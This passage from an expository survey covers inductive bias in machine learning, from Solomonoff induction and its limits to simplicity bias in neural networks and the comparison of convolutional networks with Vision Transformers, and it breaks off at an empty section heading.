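A better algorithm would not solve the problem. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. For any computable predictor, we can construct a sequence it fails to predict. The next bit is 1 if the predictor gives a 1 a probability of one half or less, and 0 otherwise. The predictor's log loss is then at least 1 bit at every step, while a program that contains a copy of the predictor and applies the same rule has no loss. Adding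 this program to a mixture helps with that sequence, but the enlarged mixture is also a computable predictor, so the same construction produces another sequence that it fails to predict.

Such a sequence depends on the predictor's own code, so it is unlikely to turn up in weather records or English text. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce it deliberately.

Ebtekar and colleagues note that the regret bound also depends on using log loss, which rewards a predictor for hedging when it is unsure. If the predictor must instead name the next bit, and its loss is the number of mistakes, then Solomonoff induction gets every bit of some sequence wrong. On the same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. No computable process generates this sequence. Ebtekar and colleagues suspect that a weaker guarantee holds for other losses.

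### The choice of language

A program can be short in one language and long in another, as in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's example of a language invented to favour one hypothesis.

The usual reply is the invariance theorem, by which changing the universal language changes the complexity of any data by at most a constant, because one can write an interpreter for any universal language in any other. If an interpreter in each direction takes 10,000 bits, the complexity of any sequence differs by at most about 10,000 bits between the two languages, which is negligible for a sequence of a billion bits. But Sterkenburg emphasises that the constant depends on the two languages. For any particular sequence, one can choose languages that make the difference as large as one likes. Since any real data set is finite, the theorem doesn't settle which language to use.

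In prediction, a bad choice of language adds at most about the length of an interpreter to the loss, but it can do an agent permanent damage. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in *Bad universal priors and notions of optimality* (2015) for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses Solomonoff induction to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Some languages give a great deal of weight to a world in which the agent loses all future reward if it ever departs from a certain policy, which can be almost any computable policy, even a very poor one. As long as the policy offers some reward, the agent keeps to it and never finds out that departing from it would have been harmless. A predictor doesn't have this problem because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

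### Length relative to available information

Ebtekar and colleagues propose measuring the length of a program relative to all the information the learner can reach, which they call its information vantage point. A program that prints *Hamlet* has to contain the text, perhaps compressed, if the learner has nothing to consult, but it can be a short download command if the learner has an internet connection. Similarly, a program in an unusual language is short for a learner that has an interpreter for it.

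Formally, they give a universal computer U a second input, q, which holds the available information. M^q(x) is the probability that a random program, able to read q, produces an output beginning with x. The rival is a predictor μ_p with code p. L stands for the total log loss. Their Theorem 3 states that, for every p, q and x,

L(M^q, x) − L(μ_p, x) ≤ MI^q(p : x) − MI^p(q : x) + c

where c is a constant that depends only on U. The term MI^q(p : x) is the information about the data x that the rival's code adds to what is already in q. It equals log₂(M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x)), where M^(p,q) is the same universal predictor with access to both p and q. The term MI^p(q : x) is the information about x that q adds to p. It cannot be negative by more than a constant, so the regret is at most MI^q(p : x) plus a constant. In words, a rival can win only by as much as its code already reveals about the data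 beyond what the learner could look up.

The proof uses M^p, a universal predictor that can read p. M^p does at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, because it can run the rival's code. The rival's advantage over M^q is therefore at most log₂(M^p(x)/M^q(x)), plus a constant. Multiplying and dividing the ratio by M^(p,q)(x) splits the logarithm into the two information terms.

If the learner can download the million-bit rival's code with a 200-bit command, its regret against that rival is at most about 200 bits plus a constant. A rival gains no advantage from even an endless supply of random digits if they are unrelated to the data, but one that contains the answers to the test can win by a wide margin. Ebtekar and colleagues also prove that a short program cannot be expected to create such information, even with random numbers. An engineer who knows only what is in q therefore cannot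 expect to write a rival that does much better than the learner.

The theorem shows that if Solomonoff induction with access to q predicts badly, no realistic alternative would have done much better. It does not show that the world is predictable. It applies only to log loss, so it does not solve the problem Leike and Hutter found with agents.

### Whether simplicity does any work

Sterkenburg, a philosopher at LMU Munich, doubts that Solomonoff induction justifies preferring simple explanations. The proof of the regret bound requires every program to have a positive weight but does not require short programs to have larger weights. He cites a theorem implying that one can generate the same family of universal predictors by tossing a biased coin to write programs, in which case a program's weight no longer depends on its length alone.

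Some preference among programs is unavoidable, because infinitely many positive weights can add up to 1 only if they shrink towards zero. This does not determine which programs get the larger weights. Any predictor has a simplicity bias in some language, since one can always choose a language that gives the shortest descriptions to the data the predictor assigns the highest probability. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity in this sense can describe any preference, so they replace it with accessibility.

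Solomonoff called his method a kind of "gold standard" for induction, and some researchers think machine learning is gradually approaching it. Sterkenburg objects that one can make any existing method count as an approximation of Solomonoff's by constructing a suitable universal language and computational limits. Calling a method an approximation is therefore not very informative unless someone also argues for a particular language, which amounts to arguing for a particular inductive bias. He thinks it is more useful to study a learner's actual bias and the problems it suits.

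Relative length partly answers him, because the learner's own information now determines much of the choice of language. But his point about approximations still holds. Theorem 3 allows unlimited computing time, so an engineer cannot use it to tell which of two programs that both run in an hour will predict better.

### Training networks on random programs

A neural network can learn to imitate the mixture without running every program. If developers draw programs at random, run them and train a network to predict their outputs, the mixture that weights each program by its probability of being drawn has the lowest average log loss. After training, the network's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts to each new sequence by in-context learning, which means picking up the pattern from the earlier part of its input.

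Grau-Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in 2024 with transformers and several kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one element at a time and carry a memory forward. Their random programs ran for up to 1,000 steps and printed up to 256 symbols. Each network trained for 500,000 steps on batches of 128 sequences. Larger networks generally predicted better. The researchers also tested networks trained on random programs to see how well they did on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, but the transformers showed only a small gain in accuracy. In related experiments, transformers trained directly on such tasks did badly on sequences four times as long as their training sequences.

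Random programs rarely do anything interesting. Cowsik and colleagues drew 164 million of them and found 1,526 arithmetic sequences but no Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic or cubic ones. They therefore trained a second network, the generator, to write the programs. The generator and the learner were both transformers and started from random weights. In each round, the generator wrote programs, a computer ran them, and the learner trained on the outputs.

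The generator earned a high reward when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights strongly in the direction they had been moving over the second half of training so far. Rewarding it for outputs that were hard to predict would have encouraged it to print random bytes, from which the learner could learn nothing. The generator had produced all five kinds of sequence by round 512. At 1,024 new programs per round, the 164 million random programs correspond to more than 150,000 rounds.

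Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible values of a byte costs 8 bits. With models of a million parameters (adjustable weights), the average loss was:

| Data | Programs from the trained generator | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
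| Small photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Loss on real data kept falling with more computation, up to models of almost 25 million parameters. This is good evidence that very different kinds of data share some patterns, although the training settings were tuned using text and DNA. A model still has to learn facts about the world from real data.

They also trained models on text from random grammars, which are artificial rules for building nested phrases. These models did better than the self-taught ones on text and code, but worse on images, music and speech. The narrower bias therefore helped where it fitted the data. Models for tables of data, covered in a later section, also learn from artificial data sets.

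Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the no free lunch theorems also apply to training on random programs, so good results on new data depend partly on the network's own inductive bias.

### What limited computation changes

A trained network only approximates the ideal mixture, and its error can be small on average but large for a single source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose total log loss, averaged over sequences drawn from the mixture, exceeds the ideal mixture's by at most η bits. The weighted average of its extra squared error over all sources is at most η ln 2. But for a single source of complexity K, the extra error can be on the order of η × 2^K.

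An approximation to Solomonoff induction can fail in situations that rarely occur in training. Suppose it matches Solomonoff induction except after one particular beginning, which has probability 2⁻²⁰ (about one in a million). After that beginning, it gives even odds for each of the next 1,048 bits. This adds less than 0.001 bits to the average loss. But if a source always starts with that beginning, the approximation predicts those 1,048 bits no better than a coin toss. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and poorly on rare problems.

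The choice of language also matters more for an approximation. If two languages differ by at most c bits in the complexity they assign to any source, the bound on the extra error includes η multiplied by 4^c, which is about a million when c = 10. Li and Teng recommend giving important but rare kinds of problem a larger share of the training data, which requires someone to decide which kinds are important. The error bound for such a group then depends on its new share instead of its original rarity.

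Limited computation also changes what counts as information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Marc Finzi and colleagues, 2026) defines epiplexity, a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. Cowsik and colleagues illustrate the need for it with AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero's trained network is far larger than the program that produced it, but the network's Kolmogorov complexity is no greater than that program's length. A learner with unlimited computation would gain nothing from the network, because it could find the best moves by brute force, but the network saves any real learner an enormous amount of computation.

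Cowsik and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training a new network on each data set and adding up how far the loss was above its final value during training. Random bytes score close to zero because the loss never falls, and a trivial pattern scores low because the network learns it almost at once. Data from later versions of their generator had higher epiplexity, and networks trained on that data predicted text, sound and images better.

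Ebtekar and colleagues remark that, with unlimited computation, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer. Their theorem therefore assigns no value to an architecture that a learner could in principle find by searching, however long the search would take. They leave a time-limited version to future work.

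## Whether neural networks prefer simple patterns

Solomonoff induction favours short programs by definition. Experiments suggest that common neural networks also favour functions with short descriptions, even though nobody builds such a rule into them. Some researchers think this simplicity bias explains why one kind of network can work in many fields.

Goldblum and colleagues base that argument on two claims: real data have much lower Kolmogorov complexity than random data of the same size, and neural networks favour functions of low Kolmogorov complexity. If both are true, an architecture designed for one field should also learn well in others, and engineers don't need to tailor a learner to each. They think the no free lunch theorems don't rule this out, because almost all the data sets those theorems average over are incompressible.

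### Compression and prediction

A classifier that does better than guessing can be used to compress the labels. Suppose a data set has a million yes-or-no labels, and a classifier gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 each time. A standard coding method can then store each label in log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, for a total of 152,000 bits. Anyone with the inputs and the classifier can recover the labels from this code. If describing the classifier takes another 100,000 bits, the labels have a complexity of at most about 252,000 bits given the inputs, a quarter of what random labels need.

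Goldblum and colleagues reverse this argument to derive their own no free lunch theorem. Random labels can almost never be compressed, so any classifier that is small compared with the data set will almost certainly predict them little better than guessing would.

The researchers compressed collections of Amazon reviews and recorded speech to 393 megabytes and 8.36 gigabytes, respectively, counting the decompression program. After shuffling, the same data compressed to 837 megabytes and 9.69 gigabytes. These figures show that the data are not uniformly random, but text and speech could still be compressible for quite different reasons. Testing a network on a kind of data it was not designed for gives better evidence of shared structure.

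### Image networks on tables

For that test, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data from unrelated fields, such as predicting advertisement clicks and flight delays, into pictures. Each pixel held one feature of a case, and zeros filled any space left over. Convolutional networks are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is false for these pictures. The researchers also discarded cases until all classes were equally common, so that always giving the most frequent answer would not help. A small convolutional network, trained afresh on each table, still predicted well.

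They then asked how much of this success simplicity could explain, using the finite hypothesis bound with a prior of about 2^(−K) for a network whose compressed description takes K bits. To keep K small, they trained only 250 to 2,000 numbers, calculated all the weights from them with a fixed random rule, and then rounded and compressed the numbers. For a network that compresses to 2,000 bits and has 50,000 training examples, the gap between training error and true error is at most 0.12 with 95% probability. On the tables, the bounds came close to the errors they measured on new cases. This is good evidence that the convolutional design does not prevent learning from tables, but it does not show that convolutional networks do as well as methods made for tables.

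Wilson applies the same kind of bound to the well-known puzzle that large networks can fit images with random labels perfectly, yet generalise well when the labels are correct. He points out that his penalised polynomial does this too, fitting structured data with a simple curve and noise with a complicated one. The bound distinguishes the two cases because a network that has memorised random labels does not compress well. For one network with millions of parameters, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set, a bound of this type guaranteed an error of at most 16.6%, with 95% probability.

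### Number sequences and untrained language models

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas. A formula could contain the number 2, the position i, addition, multiplication and division rounded down. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula, and looked at the probability that versions of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, gave to its first 30 digits. The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, and the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did.

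GPT-3 had read a great deal of text, so it could have learned this preference from the data. To separate the two, the researchers generated sequences of two symbols from GPT-2, an earlier model, with random weights and no training. Here the complexity of a sequence was the length of the shortest block that produces it by repetition, so 0, 0, 0, … scores 1 and 0, 1, 0, 1, … scores 2. Among sequences of ten symbols, the untrained models produced the simple ones far more often than chance would. Among sequences of 100 symbols, the average complexity was:

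| Source of sequences | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| GPT-2 Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

Uniformly random sequences averaged 98.36. With 100,000 sequences from each source, chance cannot explain the difference between 98.36 and 98.00, but the difference is tiny, and most of the preference on this measure appears only with training. The measure is crude, however, because changing one symbol in a row of a hundred 0s to a 1 raises the score from 1 to more than 50. An untrained model could therefore produce many nearly regular sequences without lowering the average much.

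### Automatic choice among models

People often read the no free lunch theorems as a reason for an expert to inspect each problem and pick a suitable model. Goldblum and colleagues reply that cross-validation could do the picking. Suppose someone trains 100 million different models and keeps the one with the fewest errors on 20,000 examples set aside for the purpose. With a prior of 10⁻⁸ for each model, the finite hypothesis bound limits the gap between the chosen model's error on those examples and its true error to √[(ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / 40,000], or about 2.4 percentage points, with 99% probability. (They give a looser limit of 3.4 points.)

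The list could include every model that fits in a short piece of code. One nearly state-of-the-art image model takes only 280 characters, or 2,240 bits at 8 bits per character. About 78,000 validation examples would keep the gap below 10 points for all programs of that length. The researchers acknowledge that nobody could train so many models, but the calculation shows that choosing a model needs far less data than one might expect.

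### A prior over Boolean functions

In most experiments offered as evidence for simplicity bias, every network has the bias, so something else the networks share could explain their success. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the bias in a single architecture.

Their networks learned Boolean functions, which give a yes-or-no answer for each combination of yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers drew random weights for a ten-layer network 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The share of draws that give a function f is its prior, P(f). They estimated a function's complexity, K, by writing its 128 answers in a row and applying Lempel–Ziv compression, which gives a low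 value when patterns repeat within the row.

The spread of the random weights controls the bias in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped curve, to transform each unit's result. A small spread puts the network in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, while a large spread puts it in a chaotic regime, where small differences grow. The prior fell roughly as 2^(−K) at a spread of 1, but more slowly at a spread of 8, which is deep in the chaotic regime.

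Mingard and colleagues then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 combinations until they made no training errors, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and picking one at random did no better than chance. The network with a spread of 1 generalised well on simple targets, while the one with a spread of 8 did much worse. The network with the larger spread typically learned functions more complex than the target, whereas the function the other network learned most often was simpler than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

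Results were similar with images. Tanh networks made more errors on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 when a larger spread or more layers pushed them further into the chaotic regime. Corrupting a quarter or half of the digit labels made the task more complex and reduced the advantage of the more strongly biased network.

### Why the bias has to offset the number of complex functions

Even the network with a spread of 8 strongly favoured simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average prior. This bias was still too weak to make a simple function a likely draw, because the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K. If each of those functions has a prior of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. At a spread of 1, the distribution over complexity was indeed nearly flat. With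 a weaker bias, each complex function is improbable, but there are so many that a random draw almost always gives one of them.

A simplified calculation shows how much this costs. Suppose there are N possible inputs, about 2^K functions for each complexity K up to N, and a prior proportional to 2^(−aK), where a is the strength of the bias. A function unrelated to the target fits m yes-or-no training examples by luck with probability 2^(−m). Adding up the priors of all the functions that do so gives about 2^((1−a)N − m), since the most complex functions contribute most. A target of complexity T has a weight of 2^(−aT). Ignoring small terms, it outweighs all the lucky functions together when

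m > aT + (1 − a)N

With no bias (a = 0), the learner has to see every input. With a = 1, the number of examples it needs depends on the target's complexity and hardly at all on the number of inputs. For a million inputs and a 100-bit target, the learner needs about 120 examples when a = 1, including the small terms, and about 10,100 when a = 0.99.

Another experiment by Mingard and colleagues is consistent with this. They discarded every function more complex than a chosen limit. All learners did best when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew in proportion to it, but the error of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed, since that network rarely settled on the complex functions now available.

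A bias toward simplicity can also be so strong that the learner fails to find complex functions when it needs them. The researchers did not test this because they could not significantly strengthen their networks' bias.

### Predicting what a trained network learns

If simplicity bias is already present in random weights, the prior should help predict which function training produces. By Bayes' rule, the probability of reaching a function is proportional to its prior times the likelihood, here the probability that the function fits the training data. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, this is about one in two when ε is 1% and one in 850 when ε is 10%.

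Calculating this for 10³⁸ functions is impossible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity:

P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

They averaged over only the five functions of complexity K with the lowest error, because the others are much less likely to fit. The prior P(K) came from random networks and the other factor from the data, without any training. They compared the prediction with networks trained from 1,000 random starts, for three targets and several sizes of training set. The prediction reproduced the main features of the results for both spreads, and using one function or fifty instead of five made little difference.

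This supports Wilson's view that good generalisation does not depend on the optimiser. But Mingard and colleagues limit their conclusion to what they call the first-order question of why large networks generalise at all. They expect the optimiser to matter for the second-order question of why one working network does better than another. They suggest that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimiser adds. They could not calculate the likelihood for images, let alone for language.

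### Which parts of a network produce the bias

Not all neural networks have a simplicity bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave networks random weights, calculated their outputs on a grid of inputs and measured how irregular the outputs were. The results depended heavily on the activation function, the simple curve that transforms each unit's result. Networks with the common choice, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, computed simple functions at every depth and weight size they tried. With tanh or sine curves, complexity rose steeply with larger weights or more layers.

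Two other common components also lowered complexity: residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the network. Multiplying internal results by one another, as attention does, raised complexity. The researchers also built a network with no preference for low frequencies over high ones. It could be trained like any other network, but it was practically useless.

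The same components mattered in transformers. When Teney and colleagues changed the activation function in an untrained GPT-2, it produced simpler sequences with ReLU and more complex ones with tanh or sine. They conclude that networks do well because researchers found components that suit real data by trial and error.

The effect of network size is less clear. Wilson reports that larger networks often compress to fewer bits after training than smaller ones do. He suggests that, as the number of weights grows, simple solutions take up a larger share of the weight settings that fit the data. In *Neural Redshift*, by contrast, adding units to each layer had no effect on the complexity of untrained networks. The GPT-2 results are consistent with both findings, since the three untrained sizes scored almost the same and a difference appeared only after training, when the larger models had also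 learned more from their data.

### Tasks that need complex functions

If activation functions control the bias, researchers can search for better ones. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* They represented the activation function as a curve with about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained a small network with the current curve, tested it on examples it had not been trained on, and changed the curve to reduce the error.

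For classifying images, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. Starting from ReLU, it arrived at a smooth variant that engineers already use widely. The result changed when the network had to label the same images by outputting a number, such as 7 for a picture of a seven, instead of choosing among ten classes. Irregular activation functions then did clearly better, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. New activation functions also helped on many tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly.

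The largest differences came from arithmetic. On addition modulo 27, networks with a learned activation function reached high accuracy on new cases about ten times faster than those with ReLU. A single activation function, learned on 22 such tasks together, averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. So a different bias can suit a whole family of problems, not just the one it was tuned for.

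A preference for simplicity can also lead a network to the wrong feature. Teney and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to CIFAR-10 photographs so that either half predicted the label. The ReLU network used only the digits, which are easier to recognise, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Networks with other activation functions relied more on the photographs, though with enough training they mostly returned to the digits. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that if engineers have failed to solve a problem for decades, a very simple solution is unlikely to exist, and one that seems to work probably relies on a pattern that just happens to hold in the training data.

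Teney and colleagues agree with Goldblum and colleagues that simplicity bias is effective on average. Their results count only against the stronger claim that the standard bias is good enough everywhere. They used small, plain networks, and larger architectures may already correct some of these weaknesses.

### Simple in which language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the language used to describe a function, so anyone claiming that networks prefer simple functions needs to specify the language. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, give an example with the 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs. In a language with nine logical operators, every function has a formula of at most 8 symbols. If the only operator is NAND ("not both"), some functions need 16, and with only "or" and "not", some need 35. The choice of language also affects which functions count as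 simpler than others.

The usual measures of simplicity agree fairly well with one another, but they can differ sharply from program length. In *Neural Redshift*, frequency, polynomial order and compressed size gave closely related results for random networks. In another experiment from the paper, a network received several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and was trained to determine whether the remainder of their sum, after division by M, was at most M/2. With M = 10, a ReLU network learned the rule. With M = 7 or M = 4, it could fit the training data perfectly but failed on new cases. The three rules have equally short programs, since only M changes, but the answers alternate faster as the sum grows when M is smaller. Parity, or whether a sum is odd or even, also has a short program and is hard for many networks to learn. The simplicity that ReLU networks favour is therefore closer to smoothness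 than to low Kolmogorov complexity, and the broad argument holds only if real data is simple in this narrower sense.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring directly how easily networks learn, which avoids the need to choose a language. They study quantifiers, words such as "some" and "most". Nearly all such words in human languages seem to be monotone, meaning that a true sentence stays true when one replaces a term with a more general one (or, for some quantifiers, a more specific one). For example, if most people in Seattle like hiking, then most like going outdoors. In their experiments, a network received a description of a situation and an invented word, and had to learn when the word applied. It learned "at least 4" and "at most 3" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", which is not monotone.

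A later experiment tested transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on a wide range of quantifiers. Largely the same meanings were easy for both architectures to learn. How monotone a quantifier was related more closely to how easily the networks learned it than to the length of its shortest formula. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik conjecture that natural meanings would have much the same order of difficulty for all sufficiently general learners. They add that the no free lunch theorems rule this out for arbitrary meanings.

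The agreement is evidence that two quite different designs share a bias, at least for this kind of meaning. It does not show that the order would hold for any learner, since both designs are neural networks and the order may come from something they share. In another recent experiment, adults learning an invented quantifier also found the monotone kind easier, which is some support for the idea that the order does not depend on the learner.

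### Past success and small data sets

The claim that real data are simple is itself a generalisation from the data sets that researchers have examined. Ebtekar and colleagues' argument about learning a bias from earlier problems applies to it, and Goldblum and colleagues accept that nobody can prove such a fact about the world mathematically. The finite hypothesis bound is a partial answer. Once a network has fitted its training data and been found to compress well, the guarantee holds whether or not the world is simple in general, provided that new cases come from the same source. But an engineer cannot use it to predict whether a network will succeed in a new field. Researchers also chose the components of today's networks partly for their success on popular image tasks, which creates a selection effect.

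Another objection is that architecture and data augmentation still make a large difference, which they shouldn't if a general preference for simplicity is enough. The bound suggests why they matter most when data are scarce. Suppose a learner needs 1,000 extra bits to describe a useful regularity, such as a symmetry. Those bits alone add 0.1 to the bound on the gap with 35,000 examples, but less than 0.02 with a million. Building in the regularity removes the need for those bits.

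Goldblum and colleagues answer that a single learner can still work for both small and large data sets. They combined GoogLeNet, a fairly small convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a larger transformer for images. The combination averaged the outputs of the two, with a penalty for relying on the transformer. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are small data sets, and ImageNet is a large one. The accuracies were:

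| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 93.8% | 75.2% | 69.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.0% | 48.1% | 81.1% |
| Combination | 93.9% | 72.0% | 81.1% |

The combination matched the better network on two of the three data sets and came within about three points on the third. The experiment supports soft biases over hard ones, as Wilson recommends. But the penalty favoured a particular convolutional network, so the advantage on small data sets still came from knowledge about images that people had built into that network's design.

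## Convolution and transformers in image recognition

Comparisons of convolutional networks and transformers on datasets ranging from a few thousand images to several billion show how far data can replace a built-in bias.

### Local filters and shared weights

A grey image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 1,024 numbers. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, so it needs 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 weights to turn this image into another of the same size. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small neighbourhood, such as 3 by 3 pixels, and uses the same nine weights, called a filter, at every position. Real layers have many filters, each responding to a different pattern, but 64 of them would need only 576 weights here.

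Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, describe a convolution as a fully connected layer with restricted weights. Suppose an image has pixels x₁, x₂, x₃ in its top row and x₄, x₅, x₆ below them. A 2-by-2 filter fits in two positions and gives two outputs:

output 1 = f₁x₁ + f₂x₂ + f₃x₄ + f₄x₅

output 2 = f₁x₂ + f₂x₃ + f₃x₅ + f₄x₆

A 2-by-2 filter sliding over a 2-by-3 image produces two outputs. A fully connected layer would use 12 weights to compute them. The convolution fixes four of those weights at zero and makes the other eight share four values, which is a hard bias. The zeros make the layer local, and the sharing makes it equivariant to shifts, meaning that when an object moves across the image, the layer's response moves with it. A network that has learned to detect an ear on the left can therefore detect one on the right. Ordinary convolution doesn't guarantee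 this for rotations, which a later section covers. Stacking layers lets each output depend on more of the image. With 3-by-3 filters, an output depends on 5 by 5 pixels after two layers and 21 by 21 after ten.

These restrictions suit photographs, in which nearby pixels are usually related. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (Walton, 2025) gives QR codes as an exception, because their sharp transitions make neighbouring pixels useless for predicting one another. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of fully connected layers, treats neighbouring pixels no differently from distant ones. If someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, an MLP would learn just as well, while a convolutional network would do much worse.

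### The Bitter Lesson

The AI researcher Rich Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit cheaper computing had beaten methods built on human knowledge of a field. Building in knowledge always helps at first, he wrote, but progress then levels off. His examples include Go, speech recognition and chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997. Early vision researchers looked for edges, "generalized cylinders" or hand-designed features, all of which the field had since discarded. Modern networks, he wrote, "use only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances".

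But convolution itself builds in human knowledge about images. Sutton also advised against building in simple ideas about space or symmetry, and convolution uses both. Taken strictly, his lesson implies that something more general should replace convolution too.

In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that one should count everything a solution requires, and that every solution so far has required considerable human ingenuity. In his view, replacing a built-in idea with more data and computing may only move the effort elsewhere.

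### The Vision Transformer

A year after Sutton's essay, *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied an almost unmodified text transformer to images. Its Vision Transformer (ViT) cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned matrix turns the 768 colour values of each patch into a vector, and the model adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. It then processes the patches like words, and each patch can use information from any other, starting in the first layer.

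The vision transformer's design still reflects some knowledge of images. Dividing an image into patches keeps neighbouring pixels together, and parts of each layer apply the same weights to every patch. But the position vectors initially contain no information about which patches are adjacent, so the model has to learn this.

The researchers pre-trained ViTs on three labelled collections and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The largest collection, JFT-300M, belongs to Google. The accuracies on ImageNet were:

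| Pre-training data | Images | ViT-Base | ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 77.91% | 76.53% |
| ImageNet-21k | 14 million | 83.97% | 85.15% |
| JFT-300M | 303 million | 84.15% | 87.12% |

When trained on ImageNet alone, the larger transformer did worse than the smaller one, and both did worse than the best ResNets, a widely used family of convolutional networks. With the two larger collections, the transformers overtook the ResNets. To find how much data this required, Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained models on random subsets of JFT-300M. A small ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute on 9 million images but better on 90 million, and a larger pair showed the same pattern.

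On the full collection, transformers needed roughly a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same accuracy. A ResNet used 3,306 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations) to reach 87.22% on ImageNet, while a ViT used 1,567 to reach 87.12%. The researchers also tested hybrids in which a ResNet processed the image first. One small hybrid reached 84.90% with 106 exaFLOPs, while a plain ViT reached 84.15% with 224. At the largest size tested, the hybrid and the plain ViT had the same accuracy for similar computation, so the built-in local processing no longer helped.

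"An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words" concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias". Its trained transformers had learned part of what convolution builds in. Nearby patches had acquired similar position vectors, as had patches in the same row or column. Each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and some heads in the early layers drew mainly on nearby patches.

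### Whether less bias is better

Some researchers inferred that less inductive bias is better when data are plentiful. MLPs allow a more extreme test of this than transformers because they have no bias specific to images. Bachmann and colleagues trained MLPs only on CIFAR-10, and the best reached 75.4% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for a small ResNet. They also pre-trained an MLP on about 12 million images from ImageNet-21k, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. After fine-tuning, it reached 94.2% on CIFAR-10. Averaging its predictions over 100 random crops of each test image raised this to 95.5%.

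ImageNet was much harder. Even with the 100 crops, the MLP reached only 57.9% on the ReaL labels, which accept any of the objects in a picture. A ViT-Large pre-trained on ImageNet-21k had scored 88.4% on the same labels. The ViT had more than twice as many weights and received images with six times the resolution in each direction, so the architecture does not explain the whole gap. But the crops point to one weakness of MLPs, which can learn to recognise a dog in the middle of a picture without being able to recognise one in the corner. Objects in ImageNet are often off-centre, and averaging over crops raised the MLP's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

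Data augmentation supplied much of the missing bias. Without it, an MLP pre-trained on the 12 million images reached only 69.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. An MLP trained from scratch on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, with random crops, flips and mixtures of images, did better. Augmentation also made the MLPs' learned features more local. People chose alterations that leave an object recognisable, so these MLPs did not learn about images from data alone.

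For a hundredfold increase in computation, the best allocation for these MLPs was about 20 times as many examples and 5 times as many weights, whereas the usual recommendation for language transformers is to increase both about tenfold. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that scale can compensate for a lack of inductive bias. Their results support this well for CIFAR-10 but only partly for ImageNet. The results do not show that less bias is better, because the MLPs never overtook the other architectures, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments were too small to test that claim.

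Transformers have biases of their own, such as the strict alternation between attention layers and feed-forward layers, the second of which process each patch separately. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, merged the two kinds of layer into one. The merged design clearly beat a standard ViT at about 20 million weights, but only marginally in the largest models, at about 300 million. The small models did better with the weaker bias, so not all built-in structure helps a small model.

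### Convolutional networks at the same scale

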